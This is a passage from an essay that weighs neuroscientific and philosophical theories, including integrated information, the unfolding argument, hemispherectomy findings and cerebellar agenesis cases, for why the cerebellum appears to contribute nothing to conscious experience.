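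The bursts affect the thalamus, which sends signals back over wide areas of the cortex. Layer 5 cells therefore belong to two sets of loops, one between cortex and thalamus and one within the cortex. Aru and colleagues think the loops with the thalamus determine whether a person is conscious, and the loops within the cortex determine what she is conscious of. They predict that any processing that bypasses these cells is unconscious, even in the cortex.

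Their evidence comes from rodents. When experimenters blew a puff of air on a rat's hindlimb, the response in the tufts was four times as strong in quiet wakefulness as under anaesthesia, and 14 times as strong when the rat reacted by moving the limb. Other experimenters trained mice to lick when something touched a whisker. Artificially raising activity in the tufts sometimes made the mice lick when nothing had touched them. Aru and colleagues suggest that the mice felt an illusory touch, though they call this interpretation bold. The mice may instead have become readier to lick.

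They state that both the cerebellum and the basal ganglia are "detached from the loop of consciousness", although the outputs of both can become conscious. This follows directly from the theory, because neither structure contains layer 5 pyramidal cells. But the experiments compared more and less active pyramidal cells in the cortex, and did not test whether another kind of cell could play the same role elsewhere.

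The Purkinje cell is a candidate in one respect because, like layer 5 cells, it receives two kinds of input on different parts of its dendrites, and its climbing fibre sets off large calcium signals there. But it inhibits its targets, and it has no direct connection to the thalamus or to the cortical cells that supply its input. The cell's place in a loop may therefore matter more than its shape. Aru and colleagues admit that almost nothing is known about where human layer 5 cells send their signals.

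### The electromagnetic field

McFadden identifies consciousness with information in the electromagnetic field that firing neurons generate. Neurons reinforce one another's effects on the field when they fire together and tend to cancel them when they fire out of step. The field also affects neurons in turn. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, he estimates that the field must exceed about 13 microvolts across a cell membrane to stand out from random fluctuations. Potentials recorded between brain cells generally range from 1 to 1,000 microvolts.

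Electrodes placed in the cerebellum also record potentials of ordinary size. But McFadden states that instruments measuring the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the head cannot detect the cerebellum. He infers that cerebellar activity does not contribute to the brain-wide field. The cerebellum's tight folds might make currents in neighbouring patches run in opposite directions and cancel out, or its cells might not fire in synchrony.

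Scalp recordings are a poor test of this explanation because the theory concerns the field at the neurons, and a signal too weak to detect outside the skull could still be strong a few millimetres from its source. A better test would measure how far cerebellar fields reach inside the brain. McFadden would also have to explain why the local field in the cerebellum has no experience of its own. He could appeal to his definition of a conscious system as one that holds information rich enough for thoughts and uses it to drive actions that report them.

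### Missing tissue and missing connections

If a cerebellum were removed and kept alive, it would still have no pyramidal cells, and its granule cells would still not excite one another. It would also lack access to memory and speech, but so would an isolated piece of prefrontal cortex. This lack of access can explain why the cerebellum contributes nothing to its owner's experience. But it is weak evidence about whether the isolated tissue would be conscious, and connecting the tissue to new systems could provide the missing access.

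| Theory | What produces experience | What the cerebellum lacks | Would the lack survive cutting it out? | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Strong causal interaction across the whole system | Interaction between modules | Yes | Tononi discusses it |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback to earlier stages | Feedback between excitatory cells | Yes | Inference |
| Global workspace | Broadcasting to memory, planning and speech | A place in the workspace | No, the lack is one of connections | Baars discusses it; inference for Dehaene |
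| Higher-order | A representation of one's own mental state | A prefrontal state that represents its activity | No, the lack is one of connections | Inference |
| Pyramidal cells | Layer 5 cells that join cortical and thalamic loops | Those cells and their place in the loops | Yes for the cells | Aru and colleagues discuss it |
| Electromagnetic field | Synchronised firing that shapes the brain-wide field | A contribution to that field | Only its causes, folding or timing | McFadden discusses it |

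### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues think that wiring cannot be what matters for consciousness. Their unfolding argument starts from the mathematical result that a feedforward network can match the inputs and outputs of any recurrent network as closely as one likes.

Call the cells A and B. Both start off, and both receive the same input I, a light that is on or off at each moment. Each cell turns on if the light is on or if the other cell was on a moment earlier:

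A(t) = I(t) or B(t−1)

B(t) = I(t) or A(t−1)

A single flash turns both cells on, and they then keep each other on. With the light off, each copies the other, so this is the pair that had a Φ of 2 bits on Tononi's first definition. After three moments, A is on if there was a flash at any of them.

To unfold the pair, give each moment its own layer of two cells, A₁ and B₁, then A₂ and B₂, then A₃ and B₃. Each layer receives the light at its own moment and passes signals only to the next. The last A cell then gives

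A₃ = I₃ or B₂ = I₃ or I₂ or A₁ = I₃ or I₂ or I₁

which is what the recurrent pair gives. No signal returns to an earlier cell, so the copy has no integrated information in the later versions of Tononi's theory. It needs six cells instead of two, and a thousand moments would take 2,000. The two systems respond at the same times. As *Time consciousness* points out, unfolding adds layers in space, not in time. This copy works only for a fixed number of moments, but *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) mentions a second method, which breaks a machine down into a one-way cascade of simpler ones.

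Doerig and colleagues combine the mathematics with three claims about method. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on reports. If two systems respond identically, scientists cannot tell them apart this way. They also cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because its relation to consciousness is what they want to discover. Anyone who holds that feedback is essential to consciousness must then either accept that the feedforward copy is conscious, which makes the theory false, or deny this without any possible evidence.

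In their example, a surgeon replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward device that turns the same incoming impulses into the same outgoing ones. The rest of her brain receives the same impulses as before, so she still says that she enjoys the sound of rain. If a theory implies that she no longer hears the rain, nothing she says or does could confirm this.

If Doerig and colleagues are right, one-way wiring does not explain why the cerebellum lacks experience, but it could still be a useful marker of structures that lack it. Feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than networks with feedback to do the same job, and the skull limits the brain's size, so Doerig and colleagues expect feedback to accompany consciousness in real brains.

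They exempt the workspace and higher-order theories, which they take to be about functions that any wiring could perform. They sketch a feedforward workspace that broadcasts information without any loops. Each layer copies the one before, and other networks can read the contents at any layer. On these theories, the cerebellum would lack consciousness because of what it does in the brain, regardless of how its cells connect.

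Albantakis and colleagues accept the mathematics but still deny that the feedforward copy would have any experience. Structure may matter to consciousness even when behaviour is the same. A surgical patient whose anaesthetic has failed is in pain but behaves just like one whose anaesthetic has worked. The parallel is imperfect because she may describe the pain afterwards, whereas the feedforward copy would never say anything different from the original.

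The weakest claim about method is that brain activity can't count as evidence. Researchers could use people's reports to learn which brain processes accompany experience, then look for those processes where reports are missing. If the rules forbid this, workspace theory fails too, because a machine could match a person's answers by looking them up in an enormous table, without any broadcasting, and its inputs and outputs would not reveal the difference. So Doerig and colleagues can't use these rules against feedback theories while exempting the theories they favour.

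Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) give a stronger reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They object that if experience can change while every report stays the same, it has no effect on reports. People's descriptions of their own experience would then be untrustworthy, yet integrated information theory takes its starting points from those descriptions. A defender can say that the conscious structure in actual brains does cause the reports, and that the copy shows only that something else could also cause them. This keeps the theory from contradicting itself, but the defender still cannot test it on the copy.

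*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* argues that unfolding a human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources, and that the copy would tend to behave differently once someone interfered with it. In the two-cell example, if B is destroyed at the start, the recurrent pair loses the signal from a flash at the first moment. If B₁ is destroyed in the copy, the signal still travels from A₁ through B₂ to A₃. The two systems behave alike only while both are undamaged, so experiments that disable cells can reveal structural differences between circuits that look identical from outside, but not which structure has experience.

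### Several absences at once

The table lists six ingredients that the cerebellum may lack. Suppose that consciousness requires some combination of one or more of them, which leaves 63 (2⁶ − 1) possibilities. An unconscious structure can rule out a combination only if it has every ingredient in it. If the cerebellum lacks all six, it can't rule out any of these combinations.

The cerebellum rules out only proposals based on things it has, such as a vast number of neurons. To rule out others, researchers need unconscious structures that have some of the ingredients. A structure with one of the six would rule out one combination, and a structure with five would rule out 31. This count treats each ingredient as either present or absent, which is too crude for ingredients that vary by degree, such as feedback. It also leaves out any ingredient that nobody has yet proposed.

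The spinal cord, the retina and the basal ganglia all contain feedback, yet neuroscientists commonly regard them as unconscious.

| Structure | Loops inside it | Layer 5 pyramidal cells | Effect of its main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar cortex | Through inhibitory cells | None | Inhibits |
| Retina | Inhibitory cells act back on the light-sensitive cells | None | Excites |
| Spinal cord | Inhibitory loops, and probably cells that excite one another | None | Mostly excites |
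| Basal ganglia | Excitatory and inhibitory cell groups act on each other | None | Inhibits |

The spinal cord is the most useful of the three. A person whose cord is completely severed at the neck remains conscious. The cord below the injury can still produce reflexes, but she feels nothing when someone touches her foot. This part of the cord contains circuits for rhythmic movements such as walking, in which excitatory cells probably keep one another active, the kind of feedback the cerebellar cortex lacks. This feedback does not seem to be enough to make the cord contribute to her experience, so the simpler loops in the retina are probably not enough to make the retina contribute either.

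A follower of Lamme could reply that the severed cord has experience of its own, which the patient cannot report. Without that reply, the theory needs a further condition, and the absence of feedback alone no longer explains why the cerebellum lacks consciousness. An excitatory output is not enough for consciousness either, since the retina excites its targets, yet visual dreams can survive its loss.

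The basal ganglia are a harder case because their loops with the cortex and thalamus start from pyramidal cells, including many in layer 5, yet Aru and colleagues count their computations as unconscious. The evidence that these computations are unconscious is weaker than for the spinal cord. Nobody can disconnect the basal ganglia cleanly, and extensive damage on both sides can leave patients with so little initiative that they hardly speak, which makes their reports poor evidence of what they experience.

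Comparing the three structures cannot distinguish between the other main explanations. All three lie outside the cortex, so they lack cortical pyramidal cells, and none is part of the workspace or the regions where higher-order representations are usually placed. Experiments within the cortex have a better chance. When feedback occurs for an object that a viewer does not report seeing, the tissue has both loops and pyramidal cells. Workspace theorists can take the missing report as support, while Lamme can say that the viewer experienced the object but could not report it.

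Aru and colleagues propose experiments on rodents, in which researchers can manipulate separate parts of the layer 5 cells. Silencing the tufts while leaving other cortical feedback intact would test the explanation from cell type against the explanation from feedback. The animal would still have to show what it had felt by licking or making some other movement.

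## Two challenges to the premise that the cerebellum has no experience

Theorists who explain why the cerebellum is unconscious usually assume that it is. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia*, for example, proposes that a lack of excitatory feedback may be why people have no conscious awareness of cerebellar activity. But people don't notice the neurons in their visual cortex firing either, and what they see still depends on those neurons. Someone can be unaware of a part of her brain that helps make up her experience. She would also be unaware of any experience that part had on its own.

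The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that the cerebellum might have a rich experience of its own that the person could never report. Peter Coppola, who has reviewed the research on consciousness, argues that cerebellar activity goes together with ordinary consciousness and that theorists have been too quick to discount it. If either is right, the cerebellum does not prove that billions of neurons can work together without any experience.

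### Aaronson, Tononi and the grid

Aaronson criticised integrated information theory in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, and the cerebellum came up only in Tononi's defence of the theory. Nobody can observe another system's experience, so Aaronson thinks the only way to test a theory of which physical systems are conscious is basically to check whether it agrees with common sense on clear cases. According to common sense, people are conscious, dogs are conscious but less so, and rocks are not.

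He then described a system on which the theory fails this test. It is a list of n numbers, all smaller than some large prime number p. At each step, the system treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points, keeping only the remainders after division by p. With the two numbers 3 and 5, the polynomial is 3 + 5x, and its values at x = 1 and x = 2 are 8 and 13. Changing either coefficient changes both values. The same holds for long lists, in which any half of the numbers affects the other half as strongly as it possibly could. After a small adjustment that makes Φ well defined, Aaronson obtained

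Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

which is half of all the information the system can hold. With about 100 trillion numbers, he estimated, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. DVD players use the same kind of mathematics to correct reading errors, and nobody thinks that starting one up creates a mind.

Tononi replied in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson shared and answered point by point in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that such systems would be conscious and offered a simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate has two inputs and turns on if exactly one of them is on. In a grid of a million gates, 1,000 on each side, a cut through the middle severs about 1,000 connections, so Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates. If the same gates form a line, a cut through the middle severs only one connection, so Φ stays tiny however long the line is.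 Aaronson found it odd that rearranging a line of gates into a grid should be enough to create a mind.

The layout matters for the cerebellum too. The row of 28,000 modules considered earlier had a joint Φ of only 2 bits. If the same modules were arranged in a square sheet, with about 167 on each side, a cut through the middle would sever 167 links, which amounts to 334 bits if their effects add up. The whole sheet would then be a single complex. Real microzones are long strips lying side by side, so a row represents them better than a sheet does, but Tononi's explanation depends on that arrangement.

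Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid seem less strange. Even a person staring at a blank wall is aware of many locations, which ones are neighbours and how far apart they are. Tononi holds that some physical mechanism must have the same structure as this experience, and that a grid has it. Aaronson objected that seeing a wall is different from being one. He added that a rope also looks like an ordered series of points, yet the theory gives a line of gates almost no experience. A reader called Will suggested a better version of Tononi's argument, that many structures associated with consciousness in our own brains look roughly like grids. That gives some reason to take the idea of a conscious grid seriously, but those structures belong to brains with many other features that a grid of gates lacks.

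Tononi's more general defence was that science often overturns common sense, such as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He wanted to test theories against established facts rather than intuition. One fact he cited was that removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, which he again explained by the lack of connections between its modules.

Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum is unconscious. Surgical removal of the cerebellum shows that it does not produce the consciousness of the person who speaks afterwards. But the cerebellum might have had a separate consciousness, as rich as the cortex's, which the surgeon destroyed without anyone noticing. Most neuroscientists would find this implausible, but Tononi had just told his critics not to trust their intuitions about plausibility when judging whether the grid is conscious.

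Aaronson concluded that Tononi must give common sense the same weight when judging the grid as when judging the cerebellum. If common sense is good evidence, the cerebellum supports the theory but the grid counts against it. If it is worthless, neither case counts for or against the theory. Aaronson would much sooner believe in a conscious cerebellum than in a conscious grid, because he can imagine neuroscientists discovering hidden forms of intelligence in the cerebellum.

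In the comments, a reader called Matt suggested a defense for Tononi. He argued that the theory is supposed to identify which parts of the brain belong to the conscious system that speaks, and that surgery gives direct evidence about this without any appeal to common sense. He considered it a separate question whether the cerebellum has a "trapped" consciousness of its own. Aaronson replied that the cerebellum's low Φ supports the theory only if we are allowed to infer from the observable facts that the cerebellum has no consciousness of any kind. If we are, he argued, then the grid's apparent lack of consciousness must count as evidence too.

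Matt is right that surgery tests where the speaking subject ends, but the theory could pass that test even if the cerebellum had a very high Φ. If such a cerebellum exchanged too little information with the cortex to form one complex with it, the theory would imply that the skull contained two subjects with rich experience, and removing the cerebellum would still leave the person's experience intact. The clinical facts therefore support the claim that the cerebellum lies outside the person's main complex, but not that its own Φ is low or that a low Φ means little experience.

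Another reader, Adam McKenty, defended Tononi's distrust of common sense. He imagined people who could feel heat in only one object, an electric kettle. Because the kettle gets hot only when it is plugged in and switched on, they might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Each of us observes consciousness directly in only one system, so our intuitions about other systems may be no better than theirs about the pan. The analogy is good, but it gives as much reason to doubt that the cerebellum is unconscious as to doubt that the grid is unconscious.

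Part of Tononi's explanation could hold even if Aaronson is right that a high Φ isn't sufficient for consciousness. Aaronson allowed that a high Φ might still be necessary, in which case a cerebellum with a low Φ would have little experience, whether or not grids are conscious. He was unsure even that it was necessary, because a system with a low Φ can perfectly simulate one with a high Φ and so behave in the same way.

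### People who lose a hemisphere

Aaronson's doubt about surgery is easier to accept for the cerebral hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere to stop severe epileptic seizures, and Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, notes that some of these patients finish college and hold regular jobs. In the Wada test, doctors inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one hemisphere, temporarily putting it to sleep. The patient names and remembers objects with the other hemisphere, and the doctors then repeat the test on the other side. The drug usually reaches only part of the hemisphere, but the patient remains conscious whichever side is asleep.

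The fact that a person can lose the cerebellum and stay conscious doesn't show that the cerebellum has no experience, because the same inference fails for the cerebral hemispheres. A person can stay conscious after losing either hemisphere, so the inference would imply that neither has experience. But a patient who has lost her left hemisphere has only the right one, so if experience depends on the hemispheres at all, hers must depend on the right.

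Someone could defend the rule by placing consciousness in the brainstem or another structure that both patients still have. Blackmon replies that all the planning and self-control of the prefrontal cortex would then be unconscious, which he considers a radical departure from neuroscience. A more moderate answer is that an intact brain has a single subject spread over both hemispheres. Both hemispheres then contribute to the subject's experience, but either one alone is enough for the subject to have experience.

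Blackmon goes further and argues that each hemisphere already has a mind in a healthy brain. He reasons that a patient who experiences the loss of a hemisphere must first have experienced working with it. He holds that this experience depends on the system doing the work, not on what it works with, and concludes that the surviving hemisphere must have had experience before the operation. The Wada test supports the same conclusion without surgery, and for each hemisphere in turn.

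This argument rests on the principle that a thing's experience depends only on its own internal physical properties. Many philosophers accept some version of this principle, but it conflicts with integrated information theory, at least since version 3.0, under which a hemisphere that belongs to a larger complex cannot also be a complex. Readers who accept the principle may still doubt Blackmon's next step, because the experience before the operation, when both hemispheres worked, could have belonged to the whole brain, and the experience afterward to a smaller system. Blackmon would answer that attaching other tissue to a conscious hemisphere shouldn't deprive it of consciousness.

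His conclusion also applies to much more than hemispheres. A person can survive a minor stroke or the death of a single neuron, so by his reasoning the rest of the brain must already have had a mind in each case. Blackmon accepts that a normal brain contains many billions of overlapping minds. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had worried that any such count would be arbitrary. Blackmon replies that we don't know how much brain matter a mind needs, and didn't know before either.

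None of this gives a positive reason to think that the cerebellum is conscious, because the argument always attributes the experience before the loss to the part of the brain that survives. If a surgeon removes the cerebellum, the argument implies that the rest of the brain was already conscious by itself. Doctors know that the left hemisphere can support consciousness because they have met people who lost the right, but they have never met anyone who lost everything except the cerebellum.

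### Recordings from isolated hemispheres

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the diseased hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but keep it in the skull with its blood supply. Blackmon worries that this could leave a conscious subject permanently isolated. The patient can't say whether it has, because the disconnected hemisphere can't influence her speech.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, looked for signs of consciousness in the electrical activity of surgically isolated cortex. They used scalp recordings from ten awake children before surgery and 7 to 35 months afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles a second became prominent over the isolated cortex, while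 the opposite side stayed in a wakeful state.

They also measured how steeply signal strength falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. In all ten children it became steeper over the isolated cortex after the operation. A comparison with 44 healthy children placed the isolated cortex between N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). But its slow waves were weaker and longer than in real sleep, and it lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

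Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that the isolated cortex has reduced awareness or none. During slow waves, cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the complex interactions that many researchers think consciousness requires. But the evidence linking slow waves to unconsciousness comes from people who can report, and it has exceptions. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people reported no experience in about 70 per cent of cases of N3 sleep. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are awake and conscious despite prominent slow waves.

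The evidence from brain scans is less clear. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes two children whose isolated hemispheres were matched by a computer classifier with those of patients in a minimally conscious state. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy, eight of whom had isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse. These hemispheres still had the activity pattern of the default-mode network, a group of cortical regions whose activity rises and falls together and increases when people daydream or remember. The network's activity normally opposes that of some other regions, but this opposition was partly lost.

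Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is either, since drugs can disrupt it during vivid psychedelic experiences and it can persist under general anaesthesia. The electrical recordings therefore seem the better evidence, although they too are indirect.

We would learn much less from a similar measurement of a cerebellum. Researchers know what slow waves mean in the cortex because they can wake people up and ask what they were experiencing. They can't make this comparison for cerebellar tissue, because no one has ever known whether a cerebellum was having an experience during a recording. Slow waves also seem to be the natural activity of cortical circuits that have lost their input from deeper structures. The cerebellar cortex lacks those circuits' mutually exciting cells, so the absence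 of slow waves there would not be a sign of wakefulness.

Cutting the connections may also change the tissue being studied. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from structures below the cortex. If they are right, we can learn little from their recordings about whether the same hemisphere had its own experience while it was connected and awake. Similarly, a cerebellum that is active in the head might become inactive once a surgeon isolates it.

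Bauer and colleagues suggest measuring the perturbational complexity index of isolated hemispheres. Researchers obtain this index by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how varied and widespread the response is. A cerebellar version would help test integrated information theory's claim that distant patches of the cerebellum hardly affect one another. But a simple response would count against cerebellar experience only for people who already accept that consciousness requires complex responses. A complex response would make it more credible that the cerebellum is a separate subject, but would not confirm it.

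### The case for and against hidden subjects

*Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the general idea that brains contain subjects other than the one that speaks. Their interest in the idea was ethical. A human brain has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken's. If the number of hidden subjects rises with the number of neurons, and all of them suffer when the main subject does, a human in pain could be suffering 400 times as much in total as a chicken in pain.

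The argument they consider has two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

If both premises are true, some parts of brains are conscious. The second premise draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a billion people in China use radios to play the parts of the neurons in one person's brain. If a mind depends only on how its parts function together, as functionalists believe, the whole system has a mind. The people in it are still conscious, so one conscious system can contain others. Block thought this result counted against functionalism, but some philosophers accept the result.

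The best support for the first premise comes from theories of consciousness. St. Jules points out that a small part of the brain can broadcast information to its own smaller parts, and it is unclear why workspace theory should count only broadcasting to the whole brain. The researcher Carl Shulman compares parts of the brain with insects, which some evidence suggests are conscious. He thinks a human brain contains many systems at least as complex as an insect's brain.

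If the number of hidden subjects were proportional to the number of neurons, most of them would be in the cerebellum. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Dividing a human brain into groups of 10,000 neurons would give 8.6 million groups, 6.9 million of them in the cerebellum. The spread of signals along parallel fibres might even count as local broadcasting.

Fischer and colleagues think the hypothesis is very unlikely. They first distinguish a theory that describes what accompanies consciousness from one that explains it. Researchers may find that people report seeing something whenever a certain kind of feedback occurs in their brains. This would not show that anything with such feedback is conscious, because the researchers studied only systems that can report. A small part of a brain may have the same kind of feedback but lack whatever else makes those systems conscious.

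The distinction also weakens the usual case for an unconscious cerebellum. If feedback merely accompanies experience in people who can report it, the cerebellum's lack of feedback doesn't show that it has no experience. A defender of recurrent processing theory needs the stronger version of the theory, in which feedback explains experience, to rule out experience in the cerebellum. An advocate of hidden subjects needs the same version to argue that they exist there.

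Fischer and colleagues' other main reply is that, on the standard version of functionalism, a state is conscious because of how it relates to sensory signals, behaviour and other mental states. On this view, complexity alone does not make tissue conscious. Evolution shaped a fruit fly's roughly 200,000 neurons to keep a whole fly alive, but it shaped a group of that many neurons in a human brain to do a small part of a much larger job. Such a group is therefore very unlikely to have the same internal organisation as a fly's brain.

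This argument works well against the idea that the cerebellum contains millions of insect-sized minds, most of which would consist almost entirely of granule cells. It is weaker against the idea of a single mind that includes the whole cerebellum. The cerebellum receives sensory signals, affects behaviour and learns from its errors, so it does some of what functionalists look for. But it seems to lack several of the functions that Fischer and colleagues suggest consciousness might need, such as selective attention and executive control. It also has no obvious need for its own pains or pleasures, since the rest of the brain determines what the body should pursue or avoid.

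A sceptic can also argue from parsimony that researchers have no reason to attribute experiences to the cerebellum, because they can explain what it does without them. Fischer and colleagues make the related suggestion that a larger brain is more likely to use its extra neurons for finer perception or for combining more inputs than for repeating the functions needed for consciousness thousands of times.

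Parsimony is a good reason not to assume a cerebellar subject without evidence, but it's less useful once someone has a theory of consciousness. If the best theory of human consciousness implied that the cerebellum was also conscious, excluding it would require an extra rule, which would make the theory more complicated. Some philosophers already add rules of this kind to prevent one conscious system from containing another. And if another person's neurons could in principle explain everything she does, parsimony would count against her mind as much as against a cerebellar subject. We believe other people have minds partly because they resemble us, and the cerebellum resembles us much less.

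Fischer and colleagues imagine a future technology that would let parts of a brain report their own states. Even this might not show whether a cerebellum is conscious, because engineers would have to connect it to systems that can remember, compare and speak before it could report anything. If the combined system then said it was conscious, nobody would know whether the cerebellum had already been conscious or the new connections had created the experience.

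### Whether the cerebellum takes part in ordinary experience

Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, disputes a different part of the usual argument. He observes that researchers have focused on the cortex and the structures beneath it and discounted the cerebellum, although brain imaging provides substantial evidence that its activity also correlates with consciousness. He adds that stimulating any part of the brain may alter experience, though some changes are much more extreme than others.

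Coppola's complaint about neglect is fair, since researchers who leave the cerebellum out of their analysis can't discover that it matters. But the cerebellum could correlate with consciousness for several reasons, only some of which would make it part of a person's experience.

A region that contributes to an experience is part of what the experience consists in. A region that only modulates an experience changes it without being part of it. A region's activity can also follow activity in the rest of the brain without affecting experience. For example, it might fall under anaesthesia because the region receives fewer signals from the cortex.

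Being necessary for experience is also different from contributing to it. Consciousness ends within seconds if the heart stops, so the heart is necessary, but no one thinks that experience consists of heartbeats. The parts of the visual cortex that process colour probably contribute to seeing red, but a person who loses them remains conscious and only stops seeing colours. Some people are conscious without a cerebellum, so it isn't necessary for consciousness, but it could still contribute to some experiences, including ones that these people lack.

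In *Neural correlates of consciousness*, Koch, Massimini and colleagues look for the smallest set of neural mechanisms that is enough for a specific experience, and they place the main neural basis of experience in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex. They distinguish mechanisms that support experience in general from those that support a particular content, such as a face, and from background conditions that merely make consciousness possible. If a person can have some experience without a cerebellum, then on this definition the cerebellum is not in the smallest set for that experience, at least in that person's brain. Coppola's evidence would then suggest that the cerebellum either is a background condition or contributes to contents that the person has lost.

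Stimulation alone cannot show whether the cerebellum contributes to experience itself or only modulates other regions that do, because the cerebellum sends signals to so many of them. According to *Effect of cerebellar stimulation on awareness recovery in disorders of consciousness*, for example, patients improved briefly after magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum, and the circuit between thalamus and cortex also changed. We would expect this if the cerebellum modulates other regions, but it could also contribute to experience itself.

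The ideal experiment would change the activity of the cerebellar cortex while holding the rest of the brain constant. The person's experience should change if the cerebellum contributes to it, but not if the cerebellum only modulates the regions that produce it, because no altered signal would reach those regions. However, the regions that control speech and memory would also receive the same signals as before, so the person would say the same thing either way. Researchers would face the same problem as with the woman whose feedforward implant leaves her reports about the sound of rain unchanged.

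They therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and each kind can mislead.

| Role of the cerebellum | Observation that would favour it | How the observation could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has a separate experience of its own | The cerebellum meets the conditions of a theory that has good support elsewhere | The theory may hold only for brains that can report |
| Is necessary for all experience | Every sign of consciousness disappears when the cerebellum alone stops working | Swelling may have damaged the nearby brainstem |
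| Contributes to the person's experience | A kind of experience disappears with the cerebellum and does not return even when the cortex is in its usual state | Instruments may miss a lasting change in the cortex |
| Modulates the person's experience | Cerebellar stimulation changes experience, and causing the same cortical change in another way has the same effect | The two cortical changes may differ in some unnoticed detail |
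| Follows activity elsewhere | Cerebellar activity changes with consciousness, but altering it makes no difference to experience | Reports may be too crude to reveal a small difference |

Researchers could also use dreams to test whether the cerebellum contributes to experience, as Tononi did with the retina. If people who have lost their cerebellum can still dream, imagine or remember every kind of experience they had before, the cerebellum probably contributed little to those experiences. If some kind of experience is missing even from their dreams, Coppola's case becomes stronger.

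The timing of the loss also matters. Someone born without a cerebellum has had a lifetime to adapt, so other brain regions may have taken over whatever it would normally contribute. An adult who suddenly loses hers has had no time to adapt and can compare her experience before and after. Her reports in the first days would be especially valuable if the injury spared the rest of her brain and she is well enough to answer detailed questions.

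## What happens when the cerebellum is missing, removed or damaged

A few people are born with no cerebellum, or almost none. This condition, cerebellar agenesis, is the closest match to the total loss assumed in the argument about consciousness. People who lose cerebellar tissue later, through surgery, stroke or degenerative disease, nearly always keep part of the cerebellum, and they often have damage to other brain structures too.

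### Three people born without a cerebellum

Combettes published the first report of a missing cerebellum in 1831, on a girl who had died in her eleventh year. She also had no pons, the part of the brainstem through which most of the cortex's signals reach the cerebellum. She had no sensory loss, according to World Neurology's *Evolving Viewpoints on the Cerebellum*, which also quotes an early author who concluded that the organs the cerebellum was thought to influence could function without it. Doctors at the time could not image a living brain, so nobody could question the girl knowing that her cerebellum was missing.

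*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old Chinese woman who came to hospital with dizziness, nausea and vomiting. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. Her pons was small and the lowest part of her brainstem was thin, but the folds of her cerebral cortex looked normal. She lacked the three pairs of arteries that supply the cerebellum, and a form of MRI that traces nerve fibres showed none of the pathways that normally connect it to the rest of the brain.

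She did not stand without help until she was four or walk until she was seven, and other people could not understand her speech until she was six. She never ran or jumped, and she did not go to school. As an adult she slurred her words and misjudged the distance when she tried to touch her nose, but she could walk unaided, if unsteadily. She had married and had a daughter. Yu and colleagues describe a mild mental impairment, though she understood and used words normally and cooperated with the examination.

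Her sensory examination was normal. In such an examination, doctors usually touch or prick the skin, or move a toe while the patient's eyes are closed, and ask what she feels. The normal result is good evidence that she had ordinary bodily sensations. It does not show what her moods or dreams were like, or whether moving her arm felt to her as it does to other people.

A scan can miss a few cubic millimetres of tissue, which would contain one or two million neurons at the cerebellum's normal density. That is less than 0.01 per cent of the usual number. Even if this woman's experience had depended on a hidden remnant, it would not have needed the other 99.99 per cent of a normal cerebellum.

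In other cases, small pieces of the cerebellum usually remain, according to NORD's patient guide *Cerebellar Agenesis* (1992, since updated). The guide also distinguishes a cerebellum that never formed properly from one that formed and was then destroyed, which matters here because the two conditions may affect the rest of the brain differently.

The effects of a missing cerebellum can be hard to work out when other parts of the brain are also malformed. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) describes a girl in Italy who was followed from the age of five to fifteen. Doctors had discovered her cerebellar agenesis on a scan after a seizure at 21 months. A later MRI showed that she had parts of both cerebellar hemispheres and of the vermis, the strip that joins them. Her cerebral cortex was also malformed, with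 many small folds in the parietal lobes and around the groove above the temporal lobes.

At five she walked unsteadily, slurred her speech and had trouble with planning, sustained attention and some kinds of memory. She was responsive and related well to people, and her perception and spatial skills matched her mental age. By eleven her language had fallen further behind, although her long-term spatial memory had improved. Her IQ scores were 73, 65 and 71 at the first three assessments and 52 at the last, when she was fifteen and too uncooperative to complete most of the tests. By then she had problems with mood, anxiety and aggression, and was taking an antipsychotic drug. Of all the assessments, the psychiatric interviews and questionnaires came closest to covering her experience.

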